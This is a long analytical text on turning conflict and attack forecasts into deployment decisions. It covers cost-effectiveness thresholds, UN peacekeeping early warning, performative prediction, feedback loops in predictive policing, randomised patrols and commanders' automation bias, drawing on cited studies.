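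Studies that try to correct for this generally find that peacekeepers help. Hultman and Corsant-Colat cite research on African missions from 2000 to 2011, in which a nearby base reduced the risk that rebels would attack civilians but made no measurable difference to attacks by government forces. *Force vs. Legitimacy*, published in Political Violence at a Glance, summarizes its author's study of Darfur, which compared changes in civilian killings between areas that received peacekeepers and areas that did not. Killings fell where peacekeepers arrived, but giving them more military power did not reduce killings further. Hultman and Corsant-Colat write that deployments have to be large enough to be effective, partly because bigger units can patrol more. Both findings could be true if patrols matter more than heavy weapons. Either way, a commander can't assume that doubling a force doubles *e*.

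These studies measure the killing of civilians, but a brigade may be more worried about bombs aimed at its trucks. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) examines a case closer to that problem, the handover of Afghan districts from international to Afghan forces. It found that insurgent violence fell sharply when Afghan forces took over responsibility for security, then surged when the foreign troops physically left. The paper argues that insurgents held back to make the withdrawal easier, then took advantage of it. An officer who looked only at the months after the formal transfer would have concluded that having foreign troops in charge had been causing attacks. The later surge suggests that their presence had been preventing some. But the study covers the closing of whole bases, so its results can't be used to estimate *e* for one platoon that visits a valley for a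 week.

A deployment may also reduce attacks in one sector without reducing them across the brigade's whole area. If bombers who see a patrol in the valley plant the same bomb over the next ridge, bombings will fall in the valley but not in the district as a whole. According to Hultman and Corsant-Colat, researchers still disagree about whether peacekeepers merely push violence elsewhere.

The brigade could measure *e* itself. Whenever two sectors had similar forecasts and only one platoon was free, the staff could toss a coin to decide which sector got it, then record attacks in both sectors and their neighbors. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a very large effect, such as a platoon halving the chance of attack from 30 to 15 percent, the staff would need about 240 sector-weeks at that level of risk, half with the platoon and half without. At fifty such forecasts a year,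 this would take nearly five years. Several brigades could finish sooner by pooling their results, provided they used platoons in similar ways.

Until then, the staff will have to judge *e* themselves, and they can at least try a low and a high value. For the valley, with *C* at 1 and *L* at 20, an *e* of 0.1 gives a threshold of 50 percent and an *e* of 0.4 gives 12.5 percent. The 30 percent forecast lies between the two, so the commander would learn more from discussing what the platoon is supposed to do there than from a better estimate of *p*.

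### Mueller and Rauh's model of prevention

Mueller and Rauh, who use newspaper articles to forecast conflict in about 190 countries, built the same reasoning into a model for governments that want to prevent civil conflict. Each month the policymaker intervenes in every country where the forecast risk is above a cutoff. An intervention costs the same whether or not conflict was coming. If it was, the intervention prevents it with a fixed probability, *p*, which corresponds to *e* here. If the policymaker misses an outbreak, there is no intervention cost, but the conflict does its full damage.

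As an illustration, they assume that an outbreak costs $100 billion and a month of intervention costs $1 billion. They then apply different cutoffs to the forecasts their model would have made from January 2005 to August 2020 and find which cutoff gives the lowest total cost.

| | Interventions work 25% of the time | Interventions work 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from *C* / (*e* × *L*) | 4% | 20% |
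| Best cutoff on past forecasts | 4.7% | about 20% |
| Interventions per month | about 25 | about 10 |
| Savings compared with never intervening | $13 trillion | $1 trillion |

The best cutoffs are close to those the formula gives, as expected if the forecasts are reasonably well calibrated. When interventions are less effective, the best cutoff is higher and fewer interventions are worthwhile.

Without the forecast, the intervention would cost more than its expected benefit. Conflict breaks out after only about 3 percent of peaceful months, so intervening in a randomly chosen country would cost $1 billion and have an expected benefit of 0.03 × 0.25 × $100 billion, or $750 million. Mueller and Rauh put the chance of an outbreak at 16 percent in the countries the model selects, which raises the expected benefit to $4 billion.

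A wrong guess about effectiveness could undo this. If officials used the low cutoff because they believed interventions worked 25 percent of the time, but the true figure was 5 percent, each $1 billion spent would avert only about $800 million in damage. Interventions would have to work a little over 6 percent of the time to break even. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that good estimates of cost and effectiveness are hard to find, mainly because nobody measures prevention outside countries that have recently had a conflict.

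The assumed loss of $100 billion per outbreak is harder to defend. Mueller and Rauh mention that Syria lost $226 billion in economic output from 2011 to 2016, so the figure is plausible for a major civil war, but they count an outbreak whenever a country has at least one conflict death after a month with none. At $100 billion each, the 2,112 outbreaks in their data would have caused $211 trillion in damage, or roughly two years of world economic output. Most of those outbreaks were renewed violence in countries that had been at peace for less than two years. With an average loss of $10 billion, the threshold for effective interventions rises from 4 to 40 percent, and interventions that work 5 percent of the time are never worth their cost. The savings in the table are therefore best read as the result of a worked example.

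Mueller and Rauh also note that their model treats each month separately, although acting now changes what a government will need to do later. And the model assumes that nobody changes their behavior because of the forecast.

The British government funded a successor, which Ruggieri and Mueller (2022) describe in *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*. The system, designed for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, combines conflict forecasts with a model of how to prevent the damage. According to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*, the ministry can use it to simulate the costs and benefits of interventions and to test its own arguments about priorities. That seems the right use for it, because officials who disagree about whether mediation works can see how much their disagreement matters before they settle on a list of countries.

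### Costs that are easy to leave out

The fuel and hours a deployment uses will appear in a budget. A deployment also has drawbacks that affect people outside the planning meeting or appear weeks later, and leaving these out of *C* makes the threshold too low.

Moving a platoon to a more dangerous sector can raise the risk in the sector it leaves. In the invented district, the model gave the highway a 5 percent chance of attack, but that was the risk with the platoon guarding it. If the platoon had been preventing half of the attacks, the risk without it would be 10 percent, and leaving would add an expected loss of 0.05 × 20, or 1 unit. If the platoon would avert a fifth of the loss in the valley, the gain there would be 0.30 × 0.2 × 20, or 1.2 units. The net gain would be only 0.2 units, before counting the march, the new camp and the lost rest. If those amount to a loss of half a unit,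 the platoon should stay on the highway, even though the forecast chance of attack is six times as high in the valley.

Deployments can also harm residents. A checkpoint can keep farmers from the market and patients from the clinic, and a house search frightens a family even if the soldiers behave well. When soldiers hurt someone, attacks on the army can also increase. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* compared places and periods to estimate how such incidents affected later violence. In Afghanistan, according to PRI (2013), each incident that killed or injured civilians led to an average of six more clashes between insurgents and US or NATO forces.

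Suppose the weekly risk of an attack in the valley is 30 percent and a platoon there prevents a quarter of attacks, or 0.075 a week. If its searches and checkpoints have a 2 percent chance each week of causing a civilian casualty incident, and each incident leads to six clashes, the deployment adds 0.12 clashes a week. A clash isn't necessarily as bad as a bomb, and the Afghan average of six clashes may not apply elsewhere. But even a small chance of such an incident could cancel the military benefit, without counting the harm to the injured civilians. The platoon might do much better if it guarded the road and didn't search houses.

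False alarms wear soldiers out. With a threshold of 20 percent, four of every five deployments at that level of risk will see no attack, as the rule intends, but the soldiers who spend those weeks waiting may not see it that way. If they become careless and *e* falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the threshold rises to 33 percent and some of the deployments that wore them out are no longer justified. A commander can reduce the problem by telling troops the odds beforehand and by not calling every quiet week a mistake, since the danger may have been real. Mueller and Rauh's model gave Lesotho a risk above the cutoff in 2014. The country had no recorded armed conflict that year, but it did have a deep political crisis and what observers called a coup attempt, with gunfire in August. *The Currents of Conflict* makes a similar point about northeastern Nigeria, where violence declined after the armed group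 Boko Haram retreated in 2015 but the long-term risk remained. Troops sent to such places are not necessarily wasted. The staff should still count these cases as false alarms, because if it explains every one as a hidden danger, its forecasts can never be shown to be wrong.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models when an analyst should alert a leader. It penalizes every alert for the burden of responding, because an analyst who faces no penalty for false alarms has reason to warn about everything. The model also treats a false alert as merely premature, which suits a crisis that is bound to end in an attack. This assumption suits counterinsurgency less well, because an insurgent group may abandon a valley for good, and the attack an analyst warned of there would then never come.

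Waiting for more certainty reduces false alarms, but the attack may come during the wait. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) calculated this trade-off for disease outbreaks. When a false alarm was treated as 10 times as bad as one period of delay, the best policy raised the alarm after 6.8 periods on average and was wrong 21 percent of the time. When it was treated as 20 times as bad, the policy took 8.9 periods and was wrong 8 percent of the time, and at 30 times it took 9.6 periods and was wrong 5 percent of the time.

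Waiting is worthwhile only if the new information could change the decision. Suppose an informant can find out whether the bomb-makers are still in the valley. If they are, the week's risk is 55 percent, and if they aren't, it is 5 percent. The two cases are equally likely, which gives the 30 percent in the forecast. With *C* at 1, *L* at 20 and *e* at 0.25, sending the platoon now gains an expected 0.5 units. Waiting a day and sending it only if the bomb-makers are there gains about 0.68, even though the platoon misses one of the seven days. If the informant needs two days, the gain from waiting falls to 0.48, and the commander should send the platoon without waiting.

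### Moves that can be reversed

Most of these drawbacks are smaller if the commander can reverse the decision. The table applies the formula to five invented measures. *L* is 20 for all of them, and *C* includes harm to residents.

| Measure | *C* | *e* | Threshold | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the convoy by another road | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5% | Next trip |
| Add night patrols | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% | Next night |
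| Move a platoon for a week | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | Within days, apart from what happens where it left |
| Set up checkpoints and search houses | 3 | 0.3 | 50% | Soldiers can leave, but residents will remember |
| Close one base and build another | 6 | 0.5 | 60% | Months |

With a 30 percent forecast, the commander could justify rerouting the convoy and adding patrols, but not the searches. He could also justify moving the platoon if he left aside what happens on the highway.

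The formula also understates the case for reversible measures because it treats the decision as final. After three days of extra patrols, the brigade will know more about the valley and can stop or do more, but it can't reverse the demolition of a base when better information arrives. A commander should therefore want a probability some margin above the threshold before he does anything he can't undo. Raids and air strikes are not in the table because an area forecast does not identify anyone as a fighter.

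Staff can match forecasts to measures more easily if they list the measures first. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, draws this lesson from flood and storm warnings and adds that organizations often build a data team before deciding what its models are for. The EU's conflict warning system estimates risks one to four years ahead, which suits slow measures such as education and youth employment programs, but a platoon commander could not use these estimates. CSET, the Georgetown center, advises commanders to authorize decision-support systems only for set times, places and purposes, and to prepare their forces to adjust the settings as their tolerance for risk changes. For an attack forecast, the commander could sign a one-page list of measures and thresholds before seeing that week's map.

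### Warnings and deployments in UN peacekeeping

UN peacekeeping missions have worked for more than a decade on turning warnings into deployments, with the stated aim of protecting civilians. The need was clear after a 2010 attack in Walikale, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Early Warning and Rapid Response Takes Root in UN Peacekeeping* (Levine-Spound, 2021) reports that about 200 fighters raped at least 387 people over four days within reach of a UN base. The base had not yet recruited anyone to keep in touch with local communities. The roads were poor, the villages were far apart, and people could not get through by phone.

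The mission in Congo later hired local staff as community liaison assistants and set up networks for residents to report threats. Unlike a statistical forecast, a villager's call that armed men are on the road implies a high probability of an attack in the next few hours, enough to meet almost any deployment threshold. The main concern is then how quickly *e* shrinks while the peacekeepers look for a helicopter. A UN peacekeeping expert told Levine-Spound's organization, the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), that acting on a warning within hours makes the difference between protecting people and arriving too late.

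For threats further ahead, missions have mostly relied on expert judgment. In *Predict and prevent*, Duursma and Karlsrud (2020) list the main tools, including a risk assessment framework in Congo and a "Flashpoint Matrix" in the Central African Republic. They argue for adding statistical forecasts, which became possible once missions were logging incidents in a shared database called SAGE. The database covers attacks, troop movements, abductions and rising tensions. They call the combination "predictive peacekeeping", and their definition includes leaders changing where they deploy staff because of the forecasts.

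Blair, Blattman and Hartman had already tried local forecasting in Liberia, where peacekeepers were deployed. In *Predicting Local Violence* (2014), they forecast violence in 242 communities for 2012 before collecting the data on what happened. They predicted up to 88 percent of the violence, but false alarms meant that only 33 to 50 percent of all forecasts were right. They suggested that peacekeepers could use such forecasts. By the reasoning above, the forecasts would justify a phone call or a visit from a liaison assistant, but probably not the deployment of an infantry company.

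The missions' actual practice was far more basic. CIVIC's *Strengthened Early Warning in UN Peacekeeping Field Offices* (2024) draws on 56 interviews in Congo and the Central African Republic. In the Central African Republic, the mission's operations center kept its list of early warnings in a Word document, separate from its incident database. UN auditors found that nobody there was responsible for checking whether agreed actions had taken place. The field office in Beni, in eastern Congo, had no duty officer at night, when many alerts came in, until it created a joint warning center in 2021. The mission in Congo tried an early-warning app but was not using it when CIVIC published its findings. The International Peace Institute (2023) reports that, more broadly, UN headquarters tends to deploy new technology before working out how it might help protect civilians.

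Peacekeepers move toward violence, but not often. Hultman and Corsant-Colat recorded 398 reinforcements across all African missions with a mandate to protect civilians over about a decade, which they think is probably far below the number of times that threats increased. Even after the worst violence by armed groups, the estimated chance that a mission would reinforce a given square in a given month was only a few percent. Reinforcements followed recent killings, so the missions were in effect forecasting that violence would continue where it had just occurred. Statistical models have struggled to beat that simple forecast, so a better model might improve the missions' choice of places less than Duursma and Karlsrud hoped, and moving sooner could bring larger gains.

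The missions responded less consistently when government forces did the killing. A mission depends on the host government's consent, so confronting the army is politically risky, which makes *C* high. The earlier research found no sign that a UN base reduces such killings, so *e* is low. Sending troops will therefore rarely be justified under the formula, and a mission that wants to protect civilians from government forces needs measures other than another base.

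There is evidence that the presence of peacekeepers reduces killings by rebels, but it does not establish that a forecast put them in better places than experienced staff would have chosen. Recent budget cuts have also left missions less able to act on warnings. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Security Council that closed bases and reduced air support were "limiting proactive intervention and timely deployment to hotspots", according to allAfrica's *UN Peacekeeping Missions Under Strain As Funding Cuts and New Threats Grow*. TRT World's *UN peacekeeping in peril as global conflicts reach an eight-decade peak* reports another speech, in which he called for artificial intelligence to help analyze data and to assess how effective the UN's responses are over time. Assessing responses would help to estimate *e*, but only if missions record what they did after each warning.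 When the auditors visited the Central African Republic, no one was responsible for keeping that record.

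## How deployments change the data and the enemy's behaviour

If a brigade sends extra troops every week to the places where it forecasts trouble, it can no longer see what would have happened there without them. Its patrols also affect which incidents are logged, and insurgents can watch where the patrols go.

Researchers call a forecast performative when people's responses to it change the outcome it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. The responses can make a forecast less accurate, as when a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up. They can also make it more accurate. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like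 a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

Developers normally choose a model's settings, written θ, to minimize its average error on data from a source that the model can't affect. Performative prediction drops that assumption. If D(θ) stands for the data an army would collect while acting on the forecasts of a model with settings θ, the model's error in use is:

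PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the forecasts and the outcomes against which developers score them.

A stable point is a model that has the lowest possible error on the data it helps to produce, so retraining it on those data gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the new data contradicts the model. Another model might have a lower error if the army acted on it instead, but the army can't find this out from data it collected under the current model.

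The lowest forecast error is a poor goal for an army, even when the error is measured after the army has acted on the forecast. Suppose insurgents attack an undefended road in 95 percent of weeks, and guards would reduce that to 15 percent. A forecast that gave the correct probability would have an average Brier score of 0.048 without guards and a worse score, 0.128, with them. An army that cared only about accuracy would therefore leave the road undefended, because near-certain attacks are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it "steering" when a model lowers its error by changing the outcomes instead of learning to predict them better.

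### A correct warning that looks wrong

Suppose a model forecasts a 30 percent chance of attack in a valley each week, which is correct for weeks without extra troops. The brigade responds to each forecast by sending a platoon, which halves the risk. After 100 such weeks, the brigade has recorded about 15 attacks. A calibration check would suggest that the model overstates the danger by a factor of two, although the forecast was correct and the platoon prevented the other attacks.

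Retraining makes the problem worse. A model fitted to those 100 weeks puts the risk at 15 percent, which is below the deployment threshold of 20 percent, so the commander stops sending the platoon. Attacks return to 30 percent of weeks, the next retraining raises the forecast to 30 percent, and the commander sends the platoon again. No forecast can be accurate under this rule, because attacks occur in 15 percent of weeks when the forecast is above 20 percent and in 30 percent of weeks when it is lower.

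Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, worked out in 1954 when a public forecast can still come true. It is enough that the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, without jumps. The commander's all-or-nothing rule creates a jump. Suppose he scales the force instead, so that a 30 percent forecast brings the whole platoon and halves the risk, while a 15 percent forecast brings half of it and cuts the risk by a quarter. If *f* is the forecast, the attack rate in percent is then:

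30 − 0.5 × *f*

A forecast of 20 percent now comes true, and repeated retraining also converges on it. Starting at 30 percent, the forecast moves to 15, 22.5, 18.75 and 20.6 percent, halving its distance from 20 each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for such convergence, ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model's settings change, γ how sharply the error curves upward around the best settings, and β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error. If the data shift too much, the forecast may never settle.

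The 20 percent forecast is stable and well calibrated, but it gives the risk with the platoon in the valley. The threshold formula for deciding whether to send troops uses the risk without them, which is still 30 percent. A commander who compares the 20 percent forecast with a threshold of 20 percent may conclude that the platoon is barely worth keeping there. He needs one forecast for a week with the platoon and another for a week without it, and the model can estimate the second only if the platoon is sometimes absent.

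A deployment can also make a bad forecast look accurate. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of courts that set a higher bail because they expect a defendant to reoffend, when the higher bail can make reoffending more likely. If house searches in the valley anger residents and some join the insurgents, the attacks that follow will seem to confirm the forecast.

### Records that follow the patrols

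Suppose two districts each have 10 incidents a week, and the army records 80 percent of incidents where it has patrols and 40 percent where it doesn't. With all the patrols in District A, the log shows 8 incidents there and 4 in District B. A model trained on the log rates A as twice as violent as B, so the commander keeps the patrols in A, and the next week's log again shows 8 and 4. The forecast then stays the same from week to week, and the model would look excellent when tested on later records, even though the two districts are equally violent.

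If the patrols had started in District B, the log would have shown 4 incidents in District A and 8 in B, and the patrols would have stayed in B. With the patrols starting in A, B would need more than 20 incidents a week, over twice as many as A, before it had more log entries than A and the patrols moved there.

An analyst who knows both recording rates can divide 8 by 0.8 and 4 by 0.4 to get the correct figure of 10 for each district. She usually has to estimate those rates from sources that don't depend on patrols, such as clinics.

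Patrols may both reduce incidents and improve recording, and the two effects can cancel out in the log. If patrols in District A cut incidents from 10 to 5 and 4 of those are logged, the log shows the same number for A as for District B, where 10 occur and 4 are logged. The districts look equally calm, although B has twice as many incidents and A would have as many as B if the patrols left.

### Evidence from predictive policing

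Much of the public evidence on these loops comes from predictive policing, in which software lists the places where crime is likely and police patrol them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, to drug crimes in Oakland for every day of 2011. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while a national health survey suggested that rates of drug use were fairly uniform across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added these crimes to the data. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most of the crime was in the places it had already targeted.

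The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop can arise but not how strong it was in Oakland. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a defense of the study, points out that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. Even representative crime data would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves how far such a loop can go in a simple model. An urn contains red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only police officer to the area of that color. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that color, which makes a return visit more likely. The officer discovers crime at its true rate, so the loop doesn't require biased policing.

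If a visit to one area has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime and a visit to the other has an 11 percent chance, the officer eventually spends almost every day in the second area. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of days between the areas is random. When the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely, and no one can tell from the records that the areas are the same.

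Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues assume that police should be divided between areas in proportion to crime. For two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, the busier one should get 57 percent of the police. If only crimes discovered by police count, it eventually gets all of them. By the study's formula, it gets 60 percent if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and 78 percent if discovered crimes have nine-tenths of the weight. An army whose log comes mainly from its own patrols would be closer to the 78 percent case.

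The study's correction discounts crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas. If patrols go to one area 90 percent of the time, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and only 10 percent of those from the other area. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's original forecasts fluctuated wildly, while the corrected ones stayed around the right ratio, though with a good deal of noise. The correction can't help in areas that patrols never visit. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a similar loop in simulations of Baltimore, where police were more unevenly distributed after about a year than on the first day.

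Field results are less alarming for crimes that victims report. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 small target boxes, chosen by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, with the type of map assigned at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports that, at average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts'. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but not more arrests per crime, and the shares of black and Latino people among those arrested did not differ significantly. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the type of map changed from day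 to day and both types of day presumably added to the same crime records.

Using victims' reports doesn't remove all bias, either. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá, found that predicted hot spots can shift from high-crime places where few victims report to places where more do. In a counterinsurgency, villages that trust the army enough to call it might look more dangerous than villages that don't.

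Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) provides the most useful field evidence on whether patrols confirm or undermine the forecasts that prompted them. In November 2019, PredPol added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it used to choose patrol areas, or boxes, in a large American jurisdiction. Police stopped receiving the boxes based on the old list of crimes, but the software kept calculating them, so Jabri could compare the boxes police received with places of similar risk that they weren't told to patrol. Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30 percent lower in the boxes police received, while traffic incidents seem to have risen there, though the rise is only marginally significant. Patrols would thus tend to undermine the forecasts of a model trained on serious crime and confirm those of one trained on traffic offenses. The jurisdiction didn't record where patrol cars went,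 so Jabri had to infer that officers followed the instructions.

The type of patrol also matters. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 districts to normal policing or to one of three responses: marked cars in the forecast areas, unmarked cars there, or telling officers about the areas. Marked cars reduced property crime in those areas by 31 percent compared with the expected number, but the other two responses made no meaningful difference. The trial had little statistical power because the areas were so small and had so few crimes. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades such evidence, rates the program "No Effects." Strong trials are rare. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 articles, and only six of them were randomized field tests that accounted for displacement,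 according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

### How insurgents can respond

The recording loop probably carries over from policing to counterinsurgency, and patrols can strengthen it by becoming targets. Insurgents may attack a platoon that drives into a quiet valley, and the firefight then enters the log as evidence that the valley is dangerous. The amount of deterrence is much less likely to carry over, because insurgents, unlike burglars, have commanders who can send them out again.

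Insurgents may respond to a deployment by moving elsewhere, but police studies disagree about how often criminals do this. Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024), a review of 65 studies, found that the benefits of patrols are more likely to spread to adjacent areas than crime is to move there. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, an experiment with policing and city services, crime appeared to move to neighboring streets in most cases. Property crime moved most easily, while violent crime may not have moved. The study suggests that people with a lasting motive look for another place, while police may permanently deter crimes of passion. A bombing campaign is violent, but its planners have a lasting motive, so an army should probably expect more displacement than police see on average.

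Insurgents may also hold back attacks, as Fetzer and colleagues argue they did in Afghanistan until the foreign troops had left. A model trained on those quiet months would have forecast that attacks would stay low. If insurgents notice that patrols leave a road after four weeks without an attack, they can wait four weeks and then use the road without meeting patrols.

A model that counts one kind of attack can be misleading when insurgents change methods. If they switch from roadside bombs to ambushes, its forecast of roadside bombs will fall even if convoys are in as much danger as before. Johnson and colleagues suggest that insurgents copied successful tactics from other provinces. They also note that mine-resistant vehicles slowed coalition forces in Afghanistan and confined them to certain routes, as in Iraq, so a tactic that worked in one country could well work in the other.

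Insurgents could set off bombs to distort the forecast. If a model gives last month's attacks a weight of 0.5, two harmless bombs in an empty valley raise next month's forecast there by one attack. Insurgents could do this without knowing the formula, as long as they knew that soldiers tend to go where the last bombs went off.

Johnson and colleagues nevertheless argue that their forecast would hold even if insurgents knew about it. Commuters know a road will be jammed at rush hour, but many join the jam anyway because working hours and the road network leave them little choice. Insurgents are similarly limited by the availability of explosives, passing convoys and local sympathy. The argument is reasonable for a forecast of how often fatal attacks will occur in a province over several years. It is weaker for a forecast of which of two roads insurgents will mine on Thursday, because they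 may easily be able to use the other one. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's traffic example, by contrast, drivers with an alternative do change routes.

### Making patrols harder to predict

In a "security game", a defender assigns patrols and an attacker who has watched them chooses a target. Suppose a brigade has one platoon to guard two roads, and insurgents attack one of the roads each week. An attack on an unguarded road causes a loss of 20 units in the valley or 10 on the highway, and the platoon prevents 80 percent of the loss on the road it guards. If *q* is the chance that the platoon is in the valley, the expected loss is 20 − 16*q* from an attack there and 2 + 8*q* from an attack on the highway. Insurgents will choose the road with the larger expected loss, so the brigade does best when the two are equal, at *q* = 0.75.

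| Where the platoon goes | What insurgents know | Average loss per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highway | Its position | 20 |
| Always the valley | Its position | 10 |
| The valley three weeks in four, on a fixed schedule | The schedule | 12.5 |
| The valley with a 75 percent chance, drawn each week | Only the odds | 8 |

The weekly draw reduces the loss by 2 units per attack compared with always guarding the valley. A fixed schedule with the same share of weeks in each place is worse than not rotating at all, because insurgents can always attack the unguarded road. The draw also leads to a loss of 12.5 if the insurgents see the platoon arrive before they choose where to attack. Randomness therefore helps most against attacks that take longer to prepare than the platoon takes to move.

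Unpredictable patrols may cause less displacement, judging from police experience. Jabri notes that offenders can learn where a traditional hot spot patrol is and go elsewhere, while PredPol's boxes change every shift. Nearly half of the boxes in the main part of the study were listed for fewer than six daytime shifts in about nine months. Crime did not rise in the adjacent boxes. But Jabri didn't compare changing boxes with fixed ones, so the study doesn't show whether the changes prevented displacement.

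Random patrols would also improve the data. If every sector has at least a small chance of a visit each week, the brigade collects some records everywhere and can give more weight to discoveries from rarely visited sectors. Assigning even one patrol in ten at random might be enough to reveal activity in a sector thought to be quiet.

### Measuring accuracy after troops start to move

Once the commander starts acting on the forecasts, the analyst needs a record of what he did as well as the forecasts saved every Sunday. She should log each forecast before he gives the order, along with the time, the model version and the data it used, so that nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the decision. Afterward she should add where the troops actually went, how long they stayed, and whether a patrol discovered each incident or somebody else reported it.

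Police departments have rarely been able to provide such records. For The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), journalists asked 38 departments when officers had patrolled the places predicted by PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than one day of data. The journalists excluded the few predicted places that officers had visited, so that deterrence couldn't explain the misses. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime. Plainfield officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols, which made the town an unusually good place to test its accuracy. The result would be easier to interpret with a baseline, since even a place with ten times the average risk will usually have no crime during one shift.

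If a commander does use the forecasts, scoring only the warnings he ignored is a less reliable test, because he may have ignored them for a good reason, such as a tip that the bomb-makers had left. Using a lottery to decide where to send platoons avoids this problem. Suppose the model correctly forecasts a 30 percent risk in 100 sector-weeks, and a lottery sends a platoon in 80 of them, where it halves the risk. The brigade should expect 12 attacks in the 80 guarded weeks and 6 in the other 20. The overall attack rate would be 18 percent, but the rate in the unguarded weeks would match the forecast of 30 percent. But with only 20 unguarded weeks, six attacks could plausibly reflect a true risk anywhere from 12 to 54 percent.

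Without a lottery, the staff can compare sectors just above the deployment threshold with sectors just below it, which should be about equally dangerous. Jabri used this method as a check and found that serious crime was again lower in the boxes that received police. An army introducing forecast-based patrols can also stagger them, drawing lots to decide which sectors start in March and which in June. Until June, the later group serves as the comparison.

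Displacement can distort any of these comparisons. Suppose two groups of sectors would each have had 20 attacks without patrols, and patrols in one group push 5 attacks into the other. The counts are then 15 and 25, which looks like a 40 percent reduction, although the total is still 40. The staff should count attacks across the whole district and, where possible, compare areas too far apart for insurgents to move easily between them.

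These methods may also leave residents, who usually haven't agreed to take part, without protection that the army could have given them. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate crime forecast for fear of bias. An army that holds troops back to test a model faces a similar question. A lottery is easiest to defend when only one platoon is available for two equally endangered sectors, since one of them will go without anyway. It is indefensible when a villager has just phoned to report armed men on the road. The staff should exclude such warnings from the lottery and decide beforehand how many attacks would end the trial.

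Comparing two kinds of protection can reduce the ethical problem. In Los Angeles, officers had target areas to patrol on every day of the trial, and only the source of their map was random. A brigade could similarly assign road guards to one sector and night patrols to another. It would learn which works better without leaving either sector unguarded, but it still wouldn't know how often insurgents would have attacked if no troops had come.

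## How commanders and staff use or misuse the forecast

A careful log records what the commander did after each forecast, but not whether he gave the forecast the weight it deserved. He may follow a poor forecast because it came from a computer, or ignore a good one for the same reason. His staff can also change a forecast's meaning before it reaches him.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying too much on a system's output. It can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on a wrong warning, or an error of omission, which is failing to act because no warning came. In the invented brigade, a commander makes an error of commission if he has read the analyst's note about the duplicate report but moves his platoon anyway because the square is red. He makes an error of omission if he never asks about the three unpatrolled western sectors because their squares are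 green.

When a map is divided into many small areas, officers can easily make errors of omission by treating an all-green map as an all-clear. If every sector has the 7 percent weekly risk calculated earlier and sectors turn red at 20 percent, the whole map will be green even though the chance of an attack somewhere in the district that week is 60 percent.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a system's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A brigade's staff might make a less dramatic version of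 this error if they decided the model was useless after a 30 percent forecast was followed by one quiet week.

A reviewer can't recognize either error from the outcome alone, since most weeks with a correct 30 percent forecast pass without a bombing. The reviewer also has to know what other information the commander had. A commander who ignored strong evidence that the bomb-makers had left, because the software still gave 30 percent, relied on it too much, even if a bomb went off that week.

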